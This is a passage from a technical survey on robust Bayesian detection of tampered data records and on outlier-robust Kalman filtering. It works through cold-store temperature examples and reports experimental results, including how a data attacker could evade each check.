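Each posterior draw contains a share and a fitted model. Hölder-Bayes multiplies the share by $n$, rounds the result to a whole number $K$, and flags the $K$ records with the lowest density under that draw's model. A record's score is the fraction of draws that flag it. In the cold store, a draw with $\epsilon = 0.12$ flags two readings. The reading of 105 is flagged whenever any reading is, so its score is near 1 if the share exceeds 2.5% in nearly all draws. A second reading is flagged only in draws with a share above 7.5%, and it is not always the same reading.

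The average of $K$ over the draws suggests how many records to inspect. Fujisawa and colleagues stress that the score is not the probability that a record is false, because the method does not model false records. To turn scores into error rates, an analyst can corrupt some records in a trusted data set and count how many the method catches.

### Results on simulated and real data

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested the method on simulated regressions with 1,000 records. They raised the response of a random share of records by 6 noise standard deviations. With 40% of records altered, the estimated share averaged 39.9% over 30 data sets. Prediction error on clean test data stayed near the noise level of 1, compared with 2.60 for the ordinary posterior and 2.32 for a Student-t likelihood with 4 degrees of freedom.

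The estimate is less precise for any single data set. In one simulated sample of 1,000 two-dimensional points, about 200 of them false, the estimated number of records to inspect was 207, with a 95% interval from 94 to 314. On clean data, the estimated share of false records still averaged about 6% for samples of this kind and 3.5% for the regressions. The share cannot be negative, so its posterior mean is always above zero. An analyst should therefore not treat an estimate of a few per cent as evidence of tampering.

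The next tests used three real or realistic data sets, one of California house prices and two from simulations of a robot arm, known as kin8nm and pumadyn-32fh. The experimenters added large errors to a random 20% of the training responses. The estimated share depended strongly on the power $\alpha$:

| Power $\alpha$ | Errors added | House prices | kin8nm | pumadyn-32fh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
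| 0.1 | 20% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | none | 5.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 24.0% | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| 1.0 | none | 9.6% | 2.6% | 13.8% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 27.7% | 21.9% | 32.0% |

At a power of 0.1, the method gave almost the same estimate whether or not a fifth of the data was false. The loss is then close to the log-likelihood, so the model fits the false records too. At a power of 1, the method reported 13.8% contamination in pumadyn-32fh, although the experimenters had added none. The model was a linear regression with normal noise, and genuine records that don't follow it raise the estimate. There is no automatic way to choose the power, so an analyst should try several values and distrust an estimate that changes a lot between them.

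With a power of 0.5, the method suggested removing 1,351 of the 6,553 training records in kin8nm. This removed 99.6% of the false records, and 97.4% of the records removed were false. An ordinary regression refitted to the remaining data predicted as well as one fitted to data cleaned using the true labels. Three general-purpose outlier detectors, set to remove the same number of records, found only 35% to 53% of the false ones, while random removal found 20%. These detectors look for unusual combinations of inputs and response and do not use the regression model.

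Cleaning worked less well on the house prices. It removed all the false records, but 17% of the removed records were genuine. In one of the five random splits of the data, the refitted model also made a very large prediction error. On the other four splits, its nominal 95% prediction intervals covered 88.9% of test prices, compared with 94.6% after cleaning with the true labels. Coverage probably fell short because the method discarded genuine but unusual records, which made prices look more predictable than they are.

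### False records that resemble genuine ones

In all these tests the false values lay far from the genuine ones. When they overlap, the estimated share is too low. At the true parameter value and in large samples, it equals

$$\epsilon\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{C}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the average of $p^\alpha$ over the false records. The overlap ratio $\rho/C$ is close to 0 for remote values and close to 1 for false records that look like typical genuine ones. The table applies the formula to the cold store with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a true corrupted share of 20%.

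| Distance of false readings from the centre | Overlap ratio | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 11.0% |
| 1.41 | 0.74 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0% |

False readings at a distance of 1.41 also bias the density-power estimate the most. An attacker who puts a fifth of the readings there does the greatest harm and hides three quarters of them. The estimated share of false readings is even lower than 5.1%, because the fitted centre moves towards them. After a shift of 0.39 degrees, it drops to about 3%, no higher than the method's estimates for several data sets without added errors.

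Fujisawa and colleagues guarantee small bias only when $\epsilon\rho$ is small, so their guarantee offers little protection against such an attack. When the attacker raises the four lowest of twenty readings by 2 degrees, the data become more tightly bunched, so the average $S/C$ rises above 1 and the best-fitting share is zero.

### Outlier models and predictive checks

Another way to find false records is to give them their own distribution $q$ in the likelihood:

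$$(1-\epsilon)\,p(x \mid \theta) + \epsilon\,q(x)$$

Bayes' rule then gives a probability that each record is false. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and $q$ is a normal distribution with the same centre as the genuine readings but ten times their standard deviation. A reading 4 standard deviations from the centre then has a 94% probability of being false, while a reading 2 standard deviations away has only a 4% probability. These figures depend on the choice of $q$, and the 4% is far too low if the attacker places every false reading 2 standard deviations from the centre.

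A posterior predictive check compares the data with data sets simulated from the fitted model. The analyst picks a statistic, such as the largest deviation from the mean, and counts how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the real one. This easily exposes a reading of 105, but the result depends on the statistic. After the attack on the four lowest readings, the largest deviation is unremarkable. The overall spread is suspiciously small, since only about 3% of simulated data sets are as tightly bunched, but detecting this requires knowing the noise level in advance.

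An attacker who expects a check of the spread can also avoid it by raising four readings that start about 0.8 degrees below the average, instead of the lowest four. This moves the mean by the same 0.4 degrees, so the cooling still switches on, but it leaves the spread almost unchanged.

### Hypothesis tests that allow for an attacker

The checks so far look for records that don't fit. An analyst who has some idea of what an attacker would want can instead include possible tampering in the test itself. González-Ortega, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing in Presence of Adversaries*, developed this approach for attackers who alter the received data or change the process that generates them. The analyst averages the likelihood of the observed data $y$ over the attacker's possible actions $a$:

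$$p(y \mid H) = \sum_{a}\pi(a \mid H)\,p(y \mid H, a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid H)$ is the analyst's forecast of what the attacker does if hypothesis $H$ is true.

Suppose the cold store's excess is either 5.0 or 5.4 degrees, with equal prior probability, and the twenty readings average 5.4. An analyst who ignores tampering puts the probability of the higher value at 83%. Now suppose the analyst thinks that if the true excess is 5.0, there is a 30% chance that someone who wants the cooling on has raised the average by 0.4. If the excess is 5.4, the attacker has no reason to act. With the same readings, the probability of the higher value is then 69%.

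Higher averages raise the probability only slightly, towards a limit of 77%, because an attacked cold store at 5.0 produces the same data as an untouched one at 5.4. An analyst who requires 80% certainty before switching on the cooling would do so at any average above 5.37 if they ignored the attacker. If they allow for the attacker, no average is high enough, and they need other evidence.

The answer depends on the 30% forecast. González-Ortega and colleagues obtain such forecasts by simulating the attacker's decision problem many times, each time drawing the attacker's beliefs and preferences from distributions that express the analyst's uncertainty about them. Their main application is deciding whether to accept a batch of items, such as shipping containers at a port or electronic messages, when some may be faulty.

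Much of the earlier work treated the problem as a game. According to the review in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the $M$-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022), several papers assume that the attacker gains exactly what the analyst loses, and some let the attacker act under only one of the hypotheses, as in the cold store example. A game-theoretic solution usually requires each side to know the other's aims and beliefs, which Rios Insua and colleagues consider unrealistic in security problems.

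An analyst who cannot predict what the attacker will do can use a worst-case test. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) constructs a likelihood-ratio test whose error probabilities fall exponentially with the number of observations, whatever strategy the attacker uses. No such test can help if the attacker can make both hypotheses produce identical data.

### Deciding what to do with a flagged batch

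A check that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of incoming batches are manipulated, and a check flags 90% of those and 2% of clean ones. The probability that a flagged batch is manipulated is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02} = 0.31$$

More than two thirds of flagged batches are clean, because clean batches are much more common than manipulated ones. An unflagged batch has about a 0.1% chance of being manipulated.

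The right response depends on the costs. Suppose that acting on a manipulated batch costs 1,000 euros, discarding a batch and collecting a new one costs 400, and verifying a batch costs 60. Verification shows whether the batch is manipulated, and the analyst replaces it only if it is. If the probability of manipulation is $q$, the expected costs are $1{,}000q$ for trusting the batch, $60 + 400q$ for verifying it and 400 for discarding it. For the flagged batch these are 313, 185 and 400 euros, so the analyst should verify it. With these costs, trusting is cheapest when $q$ is below 10% and discarding is cheapest when it is above 85%.

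If verification cost 300 euros instead of 60, the expected cost of choosing it would be 425 euros. Trusting the flagged batch would then be the cheapest option, even though it has a 31% chance of being manipulated.

A second flag from an independent check with the same error rates would raise the probability to 95%, enough to justify discarding the batch. But two checks that both look for extreme values aren't independent, since one attack can evade both. The attacker also has more control over the 90% detection rate than over the other numbers. If the attacker learns how the check works and the rate falls to 10%, a flagged batch has less than a 5% chance of being manipulated, and the analyst should trust it. The analyst should therefore estimate the detection rate by testing the check against an attacker who knows how it works, as past attacks may be a poor guide.

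### Alterations that leave no suspicious record

Scoring individual records does not reveal deletions, because the deleted records are not there to score and the remaining ones are genuine. For example, the absence of seven homes from the radon survey would not have made any of the other 912 look false.

Copied records are easier to find than deleted ones, at least when exact duplicates are rare in the original data. Removing duplicates undoes the copying in the attacks of Carreau and colleagues, but it doesn't restore the deleted records and can discard good data. For example, temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree often coincide by chance, so an analyst would also have to compare time stamps or serial numbers. An attacker who can edit values could add a small random amount to each copy so that no two records match exactly.

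Automatic cleaning may even help the attacker. An outlier detector would probably flag the extreme but genuine record in the Mexican microcredit data whose deletion raises the estimated loan effect. A routine that removed every flagged record would then move the estimate in the direction the attacker wanted. It is safer to investigate flagged records and report whether leaving them out changes the decision.

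### Evidence from outside the data set

An analyst cannot detect a missing record from the data alone and needs to know how many records there should be. A sensor that reports once an hour produces 24 readings a day, so a single deletion is immediately noticeable. The expected count is much less useful when the number of records varies naturally. If the size of a 16,560-record data set followed a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation would be about 129 records, and twenty deletions would go unnoticed. For the microcredit trial, the analyst would need an enrolment register that lists every participant.

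*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Batch Acceptance Problems* studies an analyst who must accept or reject a batch based only on its size, while an attacker may inject faulty items or make good ones faulty. Only injection changes the size. An attacker can also keep the record count correct by deleting one record and copying another, so comparing individual identifiers is a stronger check than counting records.

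Provenance records show where each record came from and who has handled it since. If the sensor cryptographically signs each reading as it takes it, the analyst can detect any later edit, and consecutive serial numbers reveal missing readings. These measures don't protect against interference at the source. If someone did warm the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, the false reading would still have passed a signature check, because the instrument did measure that temperature.

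Repeat sampling can catch plausible false values, because it compares each record with a new measurement or the original document. If a share $\epsilon$ of records is false and the analyst rechecks $m$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^m$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, an analyst needs to recheck 14 randomly chosen records if 20% are false, 299 if 1% are, and about 2,500 if 0.12% are, as in the microcredit attack. Random rechecks are therefore good for detecting widespread corruption but likely to miss a few well-chosen changes. To find those, the analyst can start with the records that most influence the conclusion.

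To detect deletions, the analyst has to draw the sample from an independent list of everything that should be in the data, such as a register of homes, and check whether each sampled item is there. In the Meuse soil survey, where the attack deleted 20 of 152 samples, checking 22 randomly chosen sites from a full list would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Rechecking records is also informative when none prove to be altered. If the analyst starts with a uniform prior on the share of corrupted records and 100 rechecked records are all clean, the posterior has a mean of about 1% and 95% of its probability below 3%. The analyst can use this posterior as the prior on the share in Hölder-Bayes, whose own estimate of the share cannot distinguish a few per cent of false records from none.

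## Filters that resist bad measurements

A filter usually has to update its estimate before anyone can recheck the latest measurement, so the update rule itself has to guard against bad measurements. Robust filters check each measurement's innovation, the gap between the measurement and the filter's prediction. One family of filters discards a measurement if its innovation is too large, while the other keeps the measurement but reduces its influence.

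Suppose a filter with one sensor predicts a state of 0 with variance 1, and the measurement noise also has variance 1. The Kalman gain is then 0.5, so in a single step a measurement of 2 moves the estimate to 1 and a measurement of 10 moves it to 5.

### Rejecting measurements outside a gate

A gate is a limit on the innovation beyond which the filter ignores the measurement. If $\hat y_t = H_t\,\mu_{t|t-1}$ is the predicted measurement, the filter accepts $y_t$ only when

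$$(y_t-\hat y_t)^{\top} R_t^{-1}(y_t-\hat y_t) \le c$$

The left side is the squared innovation in units of the measurement noise. When the filter rejects a measurement, it skips the update step, so the estimate stays at its predicted value and the variance does not shrink. In the example, a gate at 2 noise standard deviations ($c = 4$) accepts the measurement of 2 and rejects the measurement of 10.

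A gate set in noise standard deviations rejects more genuine data than an analyst might expect. Innovations vary because of both the noise and the uncertainty in the prediction, so their variance in the example is 2, compared with 1 for the noise alone. A gate at 2 noise standard deviations therefore rejects 16% of genuine measurements, while a gate at 2 innovation standard deviations would reject 5%.

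Wang and colleagues developed a probabilistic gate in 2018. Their filter gives each measurement a hidden label, genuine or outlier, and alternately estimates the state and the probability that the measurement is genuine. It skips the update if that probability is close to zero.

### Heavy-tailed noise and variational Bayes

The second family includes filters that replace the normal noise model with a heavy-tailed one, such as a Student-t distribution. A Student-t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, so the analyst can write the noise variance as $R/w$ and give the unknown precision factor $w$ a gamma distribution. A small $w$ means the measurement is very noisy.

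If $w$ were known, the Kalman update would be exact. Since it is not, the filter uses a variational approximation that treats the state and $w$ as independent, and updates each in turn. For one sensor and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the average precision factor is

$$\bar w = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu + \mathbb{E}\big[(y-H\theta)^2\big]/R}$$

The filter then repeats the Kalman update with noise variance $R/\bar w$, recalculates $\bar w$ from the new estimate, and continues until the estimate and $\bar w$ stop changing. In the example with $\nu = 4$, a measurement of 10 gets a final precision factor of 0.05 and moves the estimate to 0.50. Each repetition takes as many operations as an ordinary Kalman update, on the order of $m^3$ for a state with $m$ components.

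Real noise is often lopsided as well as heavy-tailed. Radio signals used to measure distance are one example. Yu, Xiu and Palomar (2025), in *Robust Filtering and Learning in State-Space Models*, use an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides but at different rates:

$$f(v) = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma}\times\begin{cases} e^{-p\,(v-\mu)/\sigma} & \text{if } v \ge \mu \\ e^{-(1-p)\,(\mu-v)/\sigma} & \text{if } v < \mu \end{cases}$$

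Here $\mu$ is the location, $\sigma$ the scale and $p$ the asymmetry. A measurement pulls on the state with strength $p/\sigma$ if it is too high and $(1-p)/\sigma$ if it is too low, however far away it lies. Yu and colleagues' exact filter reprocesses the whole history at every step, so they also give a fast version that approximates each prediction with a normal distribution. They report robust performance under several kinds of simulated noise without manual tuning.

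An attacker can exploit this asymmetry, however. With $p = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, a very high measurement in the example raises the most probable state by 0.2, but a very low one lowers it by 0.8. Because the model is fitted to accidental errors that usually run high, an attacker can move the estimate four times as far down as up.

### Huber-loss and particle filters

A Huber-loss filter picks the state that best balances the Huber loss on the measurement error against distance from the prediction. With a threshold of 2 noise standard deviations, any measurement above 4 in the example moves the estimate to exactly 2. Finding this state generally requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

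Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, replace the full solution with a few simple iterations, starting from the prediction $\hat\theta^0 = \mu_{t|t-1}$:

$$\hat\theta^{k} = \hat\theta^{k-1} + K_t\,\sigma\big(y_t-H_t\hat\theta^{k-1}\big) + (I-K_tH_t)\,\rho\big(\hat\theta^0-\hat\theta^{k-1}\big)$$

The functions $\sigma$ and $\rho$ leave short vectors unchanged and shorten long ones to a threshold. In the first iteration the last term is zero, so the filter only clips the innovation. A measurement of 10 then counts as 2 and moves the estimate to 1. Later iterations also limit the pull back towards the prediction, which lets the filter follow sudden changes in the state. If the system does not change over time, the analyst can calculate the gain in advance. Each step then takes on the order of $m^2$ operations plus the number of state components times the number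 of sensors. For a large state, this is much less than a full Kalman update takes.

A particle filter represents the posterior with many simulated states, called particles, and weights each by how well it explains the measurement. It can use almost any noise model or robust loss. *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) demonstrates a version that samples only the noise scale and estimates the rest with Kalman updates. In one simulated run with occasional outliers, its error was 0.037 and its 90% intervals covered the truth 87% of the time, compared with 0.074 and 76% for a Kalman filter.

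Yu and colleagues note that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the number of state components. Even in small problems, most particles can end up with negligible weight. *Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (2026) describes a nonlinear tracking test in which this happened because the measurements were consistent with only a thin, curved region of states. The paper's filter, which applies a variational Student-t update to each part of a mixture of normal distributions, had the lowest error. It was still somewhat overconfident, as were the two filters it beat.

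### The weighted observation likelihood filter

Duran-Martin and colleagues designed their filter to keep the cost of an ordinary Kalman update. It is a generalised posterior whose loss is the normal negative log-likelihood multiplied by a weight $w_t^2$, which depends on the innovation. Because the weight is a fixed number once the measurement has arrived, the posterior stays normal. Each step runs as follows:

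1. Predict the mean $\mu_{t|t-1}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{t|t-1}$ as in the Kalman filter.
2. Calculate the predicted measurement $\hat y_t = H_t\,\mu_{t|t-1}$ and the weight $w_t = W(y_t,\hat y_t)$.
3. Update the covariance, gain and mean:

$$\Sigma_t^{-1} = \Sigma_{t|t-1}^{-1} + w_t^2 H_t^{\top}R_t^{-1}H_t, \qquad K_t = w_t^2\,\Sigma_t H_t^{\top}R_t^{-1}, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t|t-1}+K_t(y_t-\hat y_t)$$

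This amounts to dividing the noise covariance by $w_t^2$ wherever the weight is above zero. Duran-Martin and colleagues propose three weighting functions. The inverse multi-quadric weight falls smoothly with the size of the innovation:

$$W = \left(1+\frac{\|y_t-\hat y_t\|^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The Mahalanobis weight has the same form but first divides the innovation by the noise standard deviation, so $c$ does not depend on the measurement units. The threshold weight is 1 inside a gate and 0 outside it, so the rejecting filter is a special case.

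The Mahalanobis weight also follows from a heavy-tailed model. If the noise precision has a suitable gamma prior and the analyst ignores the uncertainty in the predicted state, $w_t^2$ is the most probable precision factor given the measurement. The filter therefore needs only one calculation instead of repeated variational updates.

In the example with $c = 2$, the squared weight is $4/(4+y^2)$ and the new estimate is

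$$\mu = \frac{4y}{8+y^2}$$

A measurement of 2 has a squared weight of 0.5 and moves the estimate to 0.67, while a measurement of 10 has a squared weight of 0.038 and moves it only to 0.37. The estimate moves the most, by 0.71, when the measurement is 2.83. After the update, the variance is 0.96 for the measurement of 10, whereas the Kalman filter's variance would be 0.5 for any measurement.

| Rule | Estimate after a measurement of 2 | After a measurement of 10 | Largest possible move |
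|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.00 | 5.00 | no limit |
| Gate at 2 noise standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Innovation clipped at 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huber loss with threshold 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom, variational | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Weighted filter, $c = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The weighted filter has the smallest worst case at these settings partly because it also responds less to ordinary measurements. A larger $c$ would increase both its worst case and its response to ordinary measurements, bringing it closer to the Kalman filter.

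### What the robustness theorem covers

Duran-Martin and colleagues measure influence by replacing the latest measurement with an arbitrary value and calculating the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the resulting posterior to the original one. They prove that this divergence has no upper limit for the Kalman filter, but is bounded for the weighted filter if

$$\sup_{y_t} W(y_t,\hat y_t) < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{y_t} W(y_t,\hat y_t)^2\,\|y_t\| < \infty$$

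The second condition requires the squared weight to fall at least as fast as the measurement grows. All three weighting functions satisfy both conditions. If the clean measurement in the example is 0, replacing it with 10 gives a divergence of 25 for the Kalman filter and 0.27 for the weighted one. No replacement gives the weighted filter a divergence above about 0.55.

The theorem assumes that all earlier measurements stay the same, so it does not limit the effect of a series of false measurements. The bound also grows with the filter's predicted variance $M$. If the noise variance is 1, the largest move is $cM/(2\sqrt{1+M})$.

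In models with several interacting unknowns, bounding the influence of outliers on one unknown is not enough to protect the others. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) uses the weighted update for the measurement parameters of a model that switches between discrete hidden states. The update bounded the influence of outliers on those parameters, but outliers could still distort the posterior over the hidden states.

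Using a single weight for the whole measurement creates another weakness when there are several sensors. If an attacker makes one of ten sensors report a wildly wrong value at every step, the total innovation is huge and the filter ignores the other nine sensors as well. Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this by giving each sensor its own weight.

### Tracking, chaotic-system and online-learning experiments

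Duran-Martin and colleagues tested the filters by tracking an object that moved in two dimensions at roughly constant velocity. The filters received only noisy measurements of its position. The experiment ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps with two kinds of bad data. In one, the noise followed a Student-t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, which produces frequent extreme values. In the other, each measurement had a 5% chance of being centred on twice the true position.

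The filters using the smooth inverse multi-quadric weight and the threshold weight tracked the object well in both cases. Wang and colleagues' probabilistic gate worked on the doubled positions but did little better than the Kalman filter under Student-t noise. A variational filter that estimates the noise covariance did not resist the outliers in either case. The weighted filters took about as long as the Kalman filter, while the probabilistic gate took 2.0 and 3.7 times as long in the two cases and the variational filter took 1.2 and 5.3 times as long. A robust particle filter was about as accurate as the weighted filters but much slower.

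The chaotic-system experiment used Lorenz96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, with 100 state components. At each of 1,000 steps, every component's measurement had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being replaced by 100. The filters were versions of the ensemble Kalman filter, which represents the state by a set of simulated copies, and each used 1,000 copies. When each used its best threshold, a weighted version and a Huber version had almost identical errors. The weighted filters were less sensitive to the choice of threshold because they ignored innovations beyond it, while the Huber filter clipped and still used them.

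For online learning, the hidden state was the weights of a small neural network, which the filter updated after each training example. The experimenters replaced 10% of the responses with random values between −50 and 50. On the kin8nm robot-arm data, the smooth weighted filter had about a third of the median prediction error of the extended Kalman filter, the standard version for nonlinear models. The variational filter and the probabilistic gate were about as accurate as the weighted filter but 6 and 12 times slower. Ordinary gradient descent was 40% faster than the weighted filter but had twice the error.

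### Later comparisons

Yang and Boyd compared several filters on a simulated vehicle and a simulated chain of three chemical reactors. In both tests, one measurement in ten had noise with ten times the usual standard deviation. The systems also received random shocks in about a tenth of the steps. The table gives root mean squared errors on one test run of 1,000 steps for each system.

| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
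|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| Weighted | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Saturated, one iteration | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Saturated, two iterations | 3.19 | 1.25 |
| Huber, solved fully | 3.15 | 1.56 |

The weighted filter reduced the error by about a quarter in both systems. The second iteration of the saturated filter helped further because it allows for shocks to the state, which the weighted filter does not. With only one test run per system, small differences in the table may be due to chance or tuning.

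*A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2025) extends the weighted filter by also enlarging the predicted covariance when recent innovations are large. In a simulation where the object's velocity noise varied over time, Liu's filter had lower errors than the original weighted filter, including in the worst 5% of cases.

### When a real jump looks like an outlier

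A large innovation can mean that the measurement is false or that the state has suddenly changed. Suppose the cold store's temperature usually wanders with variance 0.1 per step, but a broken door seal permanently raises it by 10 degrees. If the measurements happen to be noise-free, a settled Kalman filter gets within 1 degree of the new temperature after 8 measurements, and the weighted filter with $c = 2$ takes about 20. A filter with a gate at 2 noise standard deviations never recovers, because it rejects every measurement after the change.

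If the gate's width is set in standard deviations of the innovation, it eventually lets measurements through again, because the filter's uncertainty grows with each rejection. With a gate of 3 standard deviations, the filter would take nearly 100 measurements to accept the new temperature.

Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, observed this failure in the Lorenz96 system when the forces driving it changed without warning. The probabilistic gate and the threshold version of the weighted filter did worse than the plain extended Kalman filter, because each rejection left the estimate further behind, which led to more rejections. In a 500-run tracking test, the smooth weighted filter had the lowest error when only the measurements contained outliers, but not when the object manoeuvred.

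The filter that Shen and colleagues propose responds to surprise by becoming less certain. It still penalises divergence from the prediction, as ordinary Bayesian updating does, but its loss averages the likelihood over the posterior $q$ before taking the logarithm, not after:

$$-\log\int p(y_t \mid \theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A wide distribution can reduce this loss by giving some probability to states that explain the measurement. In the one-sensor example, a measurement of 10 moves the estimate to 0.99 and raises the variance from 1 to 8.1. If the next measurement is also 10 and the state has not drifted, the estimate moves to 3.8, compared with 0.74 for the weighted filter. The new filter has no threshold to set, but it ran 10 to 20 times slower than the Kalman filter. It was the better choice in the tracking tests where the object manoeuvred or its motion had heavy-tailed noise.

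Faster recovery also helps an attacker who keeps sending measurements of 10. A genuine jump and a hijacked sensor can produce identical measurements, so any filter that follows one will follow the other. In the saturated filter, the trade-off depends on the number of iterations. With a threshold of 2 for the measurement and 0.1 for the state, a measurement of 10 moves the estimate to 1.95 after two iterations, but to 9.9 at convergence. The analyst needs an independent sensor to tell a genuine jump from a hijacked sensor.

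### Setting the threshold

A threshold that is too high lets false measurements through, and one that is too low rejects genuine ones. In the tracking experiment, the threshold filter wrongly rejected about 7% of measurements on the data with doubled positions, which caused some unusually large errors. One rejection can also lead to more, because the state keeps drifting while the filter ignores measurements, making the next genuine measurement more likely to exceed the threshold.

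Filters have particular trouble at the start of a stream. In a simulated regression, all the filters Duran-Martin and colleagues tested did worse on the earliest data, when there was too little information to tell good measurements from bad.

They chose thresholds by minimising the error on the first trial of each experiment. In the tracking and Lorenz96 tests, calculating that error required the true state, which an analyst does not usually have. Yang and Boyd instead tried 20 values for each threshold on a separate run and kept those that gave the best predictions of the next measurement. An analyst can do this with past data, but if those data contain a slow manipulation, the method may favour thresholds that let the filter follow it.

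Robust settings also make a filter less accurate when the data contain no outliers. When Yang and Boyd removed the outliers from their test data, the saturated filter's error was 1.50 for the vehicle and 0.78 for the reactors, compared with 1.40 and 0.68 for the Kalman filter. An analyst should therefore test a proposed threshold on clean data, data with outliers and data with genuine jumps.

### Many small pulls in one direction

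All these studies generated bad data at random or changed the system's behaviour without regard to the filter. None tested an attacker who watched the estimate and chose each false measurement accordingly.

Such an attacker can run a copy of the filter and always report 1 degree more than it predicts. In the cold store with a wandering temperature, the innovations of a settled Kalman filter have a standard deviation of 1.17 degrees, so each false measurement looks ordinary and passes any sensible gate. Each one raises the Kalman filter's estimate by 0.27 degrees and the estimate of the weighted filter with $c = 2$ by 0.25. After 20 measurements, the estimates have risen by 5.4 and 4.9 degrees, so the weighting has prevented less than a tenth of the rise.

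More extreme measurements can move the weighted filter's estimate faster. The filter gives them little weight, so its uncertainty grows and later measurements have more influence. Once the filter has settled, one measurement can move the estimate by at most 0.32 degrees. After ten measurements so extreme that the filter effectively ignores them, the limit is 0.89 degrees. If the attacker keeps every innovation equally large, the estimate eventually moves by almost $c\sqrt{Q}$ per step, or 0.63 degrees.

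*Robust Filtering* (Chughtai, 2024), a doctoral thesis, treats sporadic outliers and lasting biases as separate problems. Biases can come from miscalibrated sensors or clock errors, and their average is not zero. The thesis develops filters for each problem and another for both together. Modelling a bias helps only if something else in the data can distinguish it from a change in the state. For example, if the only sensor reports temperature plus an unknown constant, the same measurements fit both a warmer store with an accurate sensor and a cooler store with a biased one.

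## Guarantees when a fixed share of measurements is hostile

The robustness theorem for the weighted filter bounds the effect of one false measurement when all the earlier ones are genuine. It doesn't cover an attacker who controls a tenth of a long stream and can send thousands of false measurements. Some other results do, but they restrict which time steps the attacker controls, and the strongest of them needs far too much computation to run.

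### Rare outliers from a known distribution

*Robust Recursive Estimation in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Observation Noise* (Schick and Mitter, 1994) is an early study of normal measurement noise under Huber contamination. It assumes that the analyst knows both the share $\epsilon$ of outliers and their distribution.

An exact filter would have to account for every possible pattern of outliers, and the number of patterns doubles at each step. However, a measurement's influence on a Kalman filter decays exponentially, so only a short window of recent measurements matters. The window's length $\omega$ is the number of steps it takes for that influence to shrink to a fraction $\epsilon$, the share of measurements that are outliers. For a random walk with unit variance in both the steps and the measurement noise, $\omega$ is five if 1% of measurements are outliers and three if 10% are.

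The method runs one Kalman filter on all the measurements and, for each step in the window, another that skips that step's measurement. A smoother estimates the state at the skipped step from the measurements before and after it. The method compares this estimate with the skipped measurement to compute the probability that the measurement was an outlier, then averages the filters using these probabilities as weights.

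The approximation error is of order $\omega^2\epsilon^2$, so the guarantee holds only as the share of outliers shrinks towards zero. The method fails when two outliers fall in the same window, because every filter in the bank uses at least one of them. If a random 1% of measurements are outliers, about four pairs per 10,000 measurements fall that close together, and an attacker could produce such a pair at will.

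In simulations without outliers, the method's mean squared error was 1.5% above the Kalman filter's when tuned for 1% outliers, and 10% above it when tuned for 10%. When an outlier from a very heavy-tailed distribution arrived, the error was about 1% of the Kalman filter's. A simpler filter that clips large innovations did almost as well, and Schick and Mitter do not settle whether the bank of filters is worth the extra complexity.

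### Comparison with an oracle

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, let an attacker choose the values of a fixed share of measurements. The attacker controls each measurement independently with probability $\epsilon$, knows the true states and all measurements, including later ones, and can coordinate the false values. The analyst knows the system's equations and $\epsilon$, but not which measurements the attacker controls.

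Even without an attacker, no filter can recover the true states exactly, because each step brings a new unknown state and only one noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues therefore compare their method with an oracle that knows which measurements are clean and ignores the rest. The oracle is a Kalman smoother, which estimates each state from the whole record. Let $z_t$ be 1 if measurement $t$ is clean and 0 if the attacker controls it. The score of a proposed trajectory $\hat\theta$ is

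$$L(\hat\theta)=\frac1T\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{z_t\,\|y_t-H\hat\theta_t\|^2}{\tau^2}+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\|\hat\theta_t-F\hat\theta_{t-1}\|^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\|\hat\theta_0\|^2}{v_0}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the state noise, $\tau^2$ that of the measurement noise and $v_0$ the prior variance of the initial state. Apart from constants, this is the negative log posterior given only the clean measurements. The oracle's trajectory minimises it, and the excess risk is how far another trajectory's score lies above that minimum.

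For any share below one half, the algorithm finds with high probability a trajectory that satisfies

$$L(\hat\theta)-\min_{\theta}L(\theta)\;\le\;C\,\epsilon\log\frac1\epsilon\left(m+d\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\log\log T\right)+o(1)$$

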